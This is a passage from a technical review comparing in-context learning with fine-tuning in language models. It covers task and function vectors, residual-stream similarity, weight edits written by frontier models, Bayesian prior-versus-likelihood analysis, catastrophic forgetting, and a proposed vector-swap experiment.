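| Doubling | 80.6% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Adding seven | 83.9% | 67.4% | 81.7% | 86.3% | 79.2% |
| Average | 89.3% | 86.5% | 87.9% | 88.2% | 88.0% |

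The averages are close, but the results on individual tasks differ. On doubling, all the trained models, including the distilled model that learned from the prompted model's answers, did far better than the prompted one. Training and demonstrations could still change the same variable, because training might set it more firmly than 16 demonstrations do. But training might also have taught the models another way to double numbers.

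### The same end point by different routes

Most of the 81 to 83% agreement between the trained models and the prompted one follows from their accuracy. If each pair of models made independent errors on every task, both would be right on 77 to 79% of items. When the prompted model was wrong, the trained models repeated its wrong answer 13 to 18% of the time, which adds one to two points. This leaves one to three points of the agreement unexplained.

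The residual stream gives a more direct comparison. Let $h_\ell$ be the original model's state at the last prompt token after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ the trained model's state. Skianis and Likas's measure compares the average shifts

$$d_\ell^{\text{ICL}} = \mathbb{E}_x[h_\ell(S,x) - h_\ell(x)], \qquad d_\ell^{\text{FT}} = \mathbb{E}_x[h'_\ell(x) - h_\ell(x)]$$

by their cosine similarity. Averaged over the layers that training affected, it was 0.41 to 0.54, depending on the training method. After the last layer it was 0.72 to 0.82. Random weight changes of matching size gave at most 0.14.

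A similarity of 0.5 means only a quarter of the squared length of one shift lies along the other. The higher values at the end are expected because the same output map has to turn both states into the same word. Skianis and Likas caution that these measures show only that training ends where ICL ends, which would be true of any accurate update.

The shifts might also be similar because the original model tends to copy its input, and both demonstrations and training have to move it away from copying, whatever the task. A random weight change doesn't control for this. A better control would be to compare the antonym-trained model's shift with the shift that French demonstrations produce.

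Context distillation trains a model directly on the prompted model's answer probabilities, yet its average similarity across layers was 0.42, practically the same as the 0.41 for ordinary training of all weights. Learning to imitate the prompted model's answers evidently doesn't make the trained model imitate the prompted model's intermediate states.

An experiment with word problems shows how far the routes can differ. Skianis and Likas looked for weight changes that would make Qwen2.5-1.5B write out its reasoning without the phrase "Let's think step by step". With each of the four changes they found, the model reasoned in at least 98% of its answers and solved 57 to 64% of the problems, but the similarity between the shift from the weight change and the shift from the phrase ranged from 0.16 to 0.95.

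### Editors that write the task vector

Frontier language models made these four changes, without gradient descent. Skianis and Likas used these models as editors, giving each one access to the smaller model's weights through a Python session. In the main experiment, four editors (Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra) received the same 16 examples and the test format. They could run the smaller model 50 times but could not compute gradients, and the instructions did not mention ICL or task vectors.

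The editors averaged 88.5 to 93.0% in the runs they finished, but about half the runs supplemented the 16 examples with input-output pairs from the editor's own knowledge. When Skianis and Likas forbade any task data beyond the 16 examples, Gemini averaged 85.8% over three splits and GPT-6 Astra 81.0%.

In 89 of 138 annotated runs, the editor's main strategy was to write the ICL task vector into the weights. Editors usually first measured the vector by subtracting the model's state without demonstrations from its state with them. In 95 runs they used the term "task vector" or "function vector" unprompted, so they were applying a known method rather than discovering it independently. Another language model classified the strategies, and no human checked its labels.

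The simplest version of the edit uses one hidden unit of an MLP. The unit multiplies two readings of its input $x$ and adds a fixed vector in proportion:

$$\operatorname{silu}(\alpha\,k^\top x)\,(\alpha\,k^\top x)\,\frac{v}{\alpha\operatorname{silu}(\alpha)}, \qquad \operatorname{silu}(u) = \frac{u}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Here $v$ is the task vector, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $k$ is a detector for the last token of an "Input: … Output:" prompt. When $k^\top x = 1$, the fraction cancels and the unit adds exactly $v$. With $\alpha = 5$, an input with $k^\top x = 0.1$ receives 0.6% of $v$, so ordinary text is almost unaffected. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, each unit requires three vectors of 896 numbers.

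This shows that a weight change can work through the same vector as demonstrations. The later layers of the original model respond to $v$ whether attention heads or an edited MLP supplies it. But the edit used a deliberately chosen vector, so the result doesn't show that gradient descent finds it.

The vector was also not enough for every task. A script that wrote the same kind of unit without an editor reached a similarity of 0.87 to the ICL shift, higher than any editor's average over finished 150-turn or standard runs. It scored 84% on antonyms and 90% on capitals, but only 38% on French and close to zero on the two number tasks. The editors often succeeded on these last three tasks by switching methods. For French translation in Qwen2.5-7B, one editor made the model treat the "Input: … Output:" format like a wording that it already answered correctly. The hidden states still converged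 on the ICL state in the upper layers.

### Why new wordings break the edits

The edited models' accuracy fell sharply when the prompt changed from "Input:" and "Output:" to "Q:" and "A:". Fable 5.1's edits scored 13%, compared with 89% for ICL. This happened because the detector $k$ responded mainly to the prompt's format. In 23 working edits, the main unit's median activation was 6.1 on its own task, 4.0 on the other five tasks and 0.00 on ordinary text. The new format did not activate the unit, so the model never received $v$.

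The editors had optimised for the format in their instructions. When Skianis and Likas told GPT-6 Astra that four wordings would count, its average accuracy on those wordings rose from 32% to 78%, but its accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%. On five other wordings, these broader edits scored only 21%.

The gradient-trained models were also sensitive to the prompt's wording. They scored 48 to 62% with the "Q:" and "A:" labels used in training, but 17 to 30% with five other wordings, where ICL scored 80%. If training had made antonyms more likely in general, we would expect accuracy to fall less when the labels changed. However, the ICL demonstrations also used the new wording, so the prompted model had 16 examples of the new format and the trained model had none. A fairer comparison would give the prompted model demonstrations in the old wording and a query in the new one.

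### A change of prior or of likelihoods

On the Bayesian account, the log-odds between two tasks are the prior log-odds plus the evidence from each demonstration. This lets us compare fine-tuning with demonstrations without measuring similarity between vectors. If fine-tuning changes only the prior, it adds a constant to the log-odds, so a graph of log-odds against the number of demonstrations moves up or down but keeps its slope. If fine-tuning changes the likelihoods $p(y \mid x, z)$, each demonstration contributes a different amount than before, and the slope changes. The same likelihoods also determine the answer to the query, so a coherent Bayesian model can't change its answers under a task without changing how it weighs demonstrations of that task.

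Consider the earlier example with only the antonym and French tasks, where each French demonstration favours French by 60 to 1. Suppose an experimenter fine-tunes the model on antonyms, with one of two results:

- Training changes the prior, so that antonym leads French by 1,200 to 1, and leaves the likelihoods alone.
- Training leaves the prior alone but changes the answers under the French task. For "clean", the model now gives "dirty" with probability 0.6 and "propre" with 0.2 instead of 0.8. French demonstrations become a quarter as likely under that task, so each one favours French by only 15 to 1.

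The table shows the log-odds of "propre" against "dirty" as the experimenter adds French demonstrations (all numbers are invented).

| French demonstrations | Original model | Prior changed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | −6.96 | −1.48 |
| 1 | 5.14 | −2.86 | −1.13 |
| 2 | 9.24 | 1.23 | −1.10 |
| 3 | 13.33 | 5.33 | −1.10 |

With the changed prior, the log-odds are 8.0 lower in every row, and two demonstrations are enough to make "propre" the more likely answer. With the changed answers, the curve is nearly flat, because the model gives "dirty" the higher probability even when it gives the French task a probability of 1. An experimenter could fit Bigelow and colleagues' log-odds equation to a real model before and after fine-tuning and check whether only the prior term has changed.

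After training Qwen2.5-0.5B on one task, Skianis and Likas gave it 16 demonstrations of each of the other five. Accuracy was 7 to 13 points lower than in the original model, averaged over tasks, so demonstrations could still largely override the training. This rules out a flat curve, in which the model always does the task it was trained on. It doesn't distinguish a raised prior from a moderate change in slope, because 16 demonstrations could overcome either.

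They came closest to measuring a slope when they gave an edited model demonstrations of the same task. With two, four and eight demonstrations, accuracy for one Gemini edit on antonyms was 89.8%, 91.4% and 93.0%, compared with 68.9%, 85.3% and 92.1% for the original model. The gap in the log-odds of a correct answer shrinks from 1.4 to 0.6 to 0.1, whereas a pure change of prior should keep it constant. But accuracy on this task levels off at around 95%, so the gap would shrink near that ceiling anyway. Testing this requires the probabilities of answers that fit each task, rather than accuracy.

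The effect of a single demonstration is harder to explain as a change of prior. It lowered the accuracy of every editor's models by 5 to 18 points on average, even though it demonstrated the right task. Skianis and Likas attribute this to the detector, which the editors had fitted to prompts without demonstrations. They describe these curves only for the edits, so the slope for gradient-trained models is still an open question.

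### Fine-tuning that makes demonstrations count

Fine-tuning can create the ability to learn from demonstrations in a model that lacks it. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) study prompts such as "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon,". The model has to infer the latent task, which is the type of attribute (here, a country), and then recall "Greece".

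A two-layer transformer was trained on artificial text about 256 subjects, each with eight types of attribute. The text had 80 filler tokens between a subject and its attribute, and the statistics of these tokens depended on the attribute's type. The model learned the facts but had almost zero accuracy on prompts made of subject-attribute pairs without filler. It could identify the attribute type from the filler tokens, but not from the other attributes in the prompt.

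Vasudeva and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on lists of pairs that used half of the subjects, and it answered correctly for the other half too. It also answered correctly when they fine-tuned it on pairs separated by one to five filler tokens and tested it on pairs with none, so it had learned more than a fixed prompt format.

Task vectors formed along with this ability. The outputs of the second attention layer clustered by attribute type, and adding demonstrations made the clusters clearer until the effect levelled off. To test whether the model used these vectors, Vasudeva and colleagues replaced an output with the mixture $(1-\beta)v_\ell + \beta v_{\ell'}$, where $v_\ell$ is the average output for the original type and $v_{\ell'}$ is the average for another. As $\beta$ increased, the other type's attribute rose in the model's ranking of answers.

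They explain the change with a simpler one-layer model with two main attention heads. For the Parthenon, the relation head reads "Canada" and "Italy" and raises the scores of all countries. The subject head lowers the scores of every attribute that doesn't belong to the Parthenon, which leaves "Greece" as the top answer. They prove that, under certain assumptions, one or two gradient steps on the relevant matrices are enough to make a model that reads explicit type labels read the attributes instead. The facts stored in the subject head don't need to change.

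In Bayesian terms, the pretrained model's log-odds hardly changed as bare demonstrations were added, but after fine-tuning they did change with added demonstrations. The prior over attribute types is not involved in this difference. But the fine-tuning covered all eight types, so it taught the model how to infer a task rather than which task to expect, and fine-tuning on antonyms alone may work differently. The relation head's output in the simple model is also just a list of likely answers, the kind of vector that Todd and colleagues designed their substitute tests to rule out.

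*Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han, Song et al., 2024) divides the model's work into encoding the task and decoding it into an answer. Han, Song and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on regression problems with 16 inputs, only four of which mattered in any prompt. The latent task was which four mattered, and there were four possible sets. Early in training, the states for all four tasks overlapped. Then the states for one task separated from the rest, and finally each task had its own cluster.

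Han and colleagues tested the layer 5 states by replacing them with the average state of a chosen task. Earlier in training, when three tasks still shared a cluster, exchanging their averages barely changed the error, but using an average from the other cluster sharply increased it. At the end of training, the average of any wrong task increased the error and the average of the right one reduced it. The code for each task and the later computation that uses it therefore developed together.

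In pretrained language models, fine-tuning earlier layers reportedly improved both the separation of tasks and in-context learning accuracy more than fine-tuning later layers did. If early layers infer the task and later layers apply it, fine-tuning helped mainly by improving task inference. But the location of the fine-tuned layers isn't conclusive evidence, because changing an early layer also changes the input to every later layer and can therefore affect both steps.

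Tanwar and colleagues found that, in medical language models, fine-tuning mostly wrote new directions in the MLPs and amplified existing ones in the attention heads. Function vectors come from attention heads, so this amplification could strengthen existing task signals. They did not test this, since they studied medical knowledge and style rather than tasks shown in a prompt.

### Function vectors and forgetting

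Fine-tuning a model on new tasks often makes it worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that the old abilities mostly survive but the model no longer activates them. They equate the function vector with the latent task $\theta$ and claim that training changes $P(\theta \mid x)$ much more than $P(y \mid x, \theta)$.

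They fine-tuned four chat models with LoRA on sequences of classification tasks, text-generation tasks or both. After each sequence, they tested the models on four general benchmarks, with no demonstrations and with five. The table shows how many points the five demonstrations added to each model's average score, which gives a rough check of whether demonstrations still helped.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After classification tasks | After generation tasks |
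|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +4.3 | −10.8 | −1.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | +5.7 | +2.2 | +0.1 |
| Mistral-7B | +13.2 | +8.0 | +5.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | +11.8 | +4.5 | +4.7 |

The benefit shrank in all eight cases. If fine-tuning had only raised the prior of the new tasks, demonstrations of an old task would carry as much evidence as before and have more to correct, so we would expect their benefit to grow. The results suggest that fine-tuning weakened the effect of each demonstration. This evidence is indirect because the benefit was measured in average scores rather than log-odds, and training without demonstrations may have made the models worse at handling prompts that contain them.

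This also complicates Jiang and colleagues' conclusion. $P(\theta \mid x)$ is a posterior, so it can change because the prior changes or because the model weighs the evidence differently (a changed slope). Jiang and colleagues distinguish inferring the task from applying it, but they don't distinguish between these two changes.

For each benchmark, Jiang and colleagues compared the function vector after each stage of training with the one from the original model. The vectors generally became less similar as scores fell and more similar as scores recovered. In one training sequence, this similarity explained 87% of the variance in scores without demonstrations on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short texts.

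Two interventions give causal evidence. Adding the original model's function vector for HellaSwag to the fine-tuned model raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points in one setting. Subtracting the function vector of the task the model had just learned instead raised accuracy from 39.5% to 49.1% at one stage. Evidently, the fine-tuned model's later layers can still use the old vector, and the new task's vector was interfering with the old task. The gain from adding the vector is probably somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best of five layers.

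An ability can survive in a model's weights without being active. For example, Gemini, one of the editors in Skianis and Likas's study, edited a model for antonyms, then edited it for capitals without information about the first edit. Antonym accuracy fell from 90.5% to 0%. The second edit left every weight matrix from the first unchanged, but it changed the embeddings of the prompt's labels, so the model treated every query as a question about capitals.

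Jiang and colleagues also used function vectors to reduce forgetting. They added two terms to the ordinary training loss:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{LM}} + \alpha_1 \sum_{(l,k)\in\mathcal{S}} d\big(h^{\text{old}}_{lk}(x),\, h_{lk}(x)\big) + \alpha_2\, \mathrm{KL}\big[P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P^{\text{old}}_{+\theta_T}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of attention heads that form the function vector, and $h_{lk}(x)$ is the output of head $k$ in layer $l$. The middle term penalises changes in these outputs on the training inputs. The last term trains the new model to answer as the old model does when $\theta_T$, the function vector for the new task, is added at its layer 9.

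In Llama-2-7B, this raised the average five-demonstration score, measured after the classification sequence, from 27.7 to 53.2, close to the original model's 54.4. These scores cover a larger set of benchmarks. Accuracy on the newly learned tasks also rose slightly, from 83.8% to 85.5%.

The model learned new tasks even though the loss penalized changes to the outputs of the function-vector heads. Fine-tuning apparently doesn't have to work through those heads, even when it is meant to reproduce the effect of a function vector. Other components may have supplied a similar vector later in the model, or changed the answers directly. The penalty may also have been too weak to stop the heads from changing as much as the new tasks required.

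### Exchanging vectors between the two copies

A swap experiment would show whether the shift from fine-tuning and the vector from demonstrations have the same effect. The experimenter fine-tunes a copy of the model on antonyms and measures its average shift $d_\ell^{\text{FT}}$ on queries without demonstrations. This shift has one component along the in-context learning (ICL) shift $d_\ell^{\text{ICL}}$ and another orthogonal to it. The table gives predictions for four interventions.

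| Intervention, with no demonstrations in the prompt | If both change one variable | If they use different routes |
|---|---|---|
| Add the fine-tuned copy's shift along $d_\ell^{\text{ICL}}$ to the original model | It gives antonyms | Little effect |
| Add only the remainder to the original model | Little effect | It gives antonyms, if a constant shift is enough |
| Remove the part along $d_\ell^{\text{ICL}}$ from the fine-tuned copy | It loses the task | It still gives antonyms |
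| Replace that part with the original model's French vector in the fine-tuned copy | It translates | It still gives antonyms |

The exchange has to take place in the middle layers where task vectors normally work, because near the output almost any shift that encodes the right kind of answer will pass the test. Training may also change only later layers, in which case the middle layers have no shift to transfer and the original model will not do the task. The experimenter should therefore choose the layer using ICL alone, before looking at the fine-tuned copy.

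Suitable controls are random vectors of the same length and vectors from other tasks. The experimenter should also test new queries and new wordings, and compare the probabilities of synonyms and French words as well as antonyms. Otherwise a shift that merely stops the model from copying its input could be mistaken for a transferred task. Because the exchange tests only average shifts, a failed transfer would not rule out a shared variable if the effect of training depends strongly on the query.

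Researchers have done parts of this exchange. Jiang and colleagues moved function vectors from the original model into fine-tuned ones, and Davidson and colleagues moved instruction vectors from post-trained models into their base versions. Both transfers worked to some extent, so fine-tuning doesn't make the models' task representations entirely incompatible. But both studies took their vectors from prompts that specified the task, not from the change caused by training on it. In the experiments above, no one made the full exchange in both directions, and it is unclear whether anyone has.
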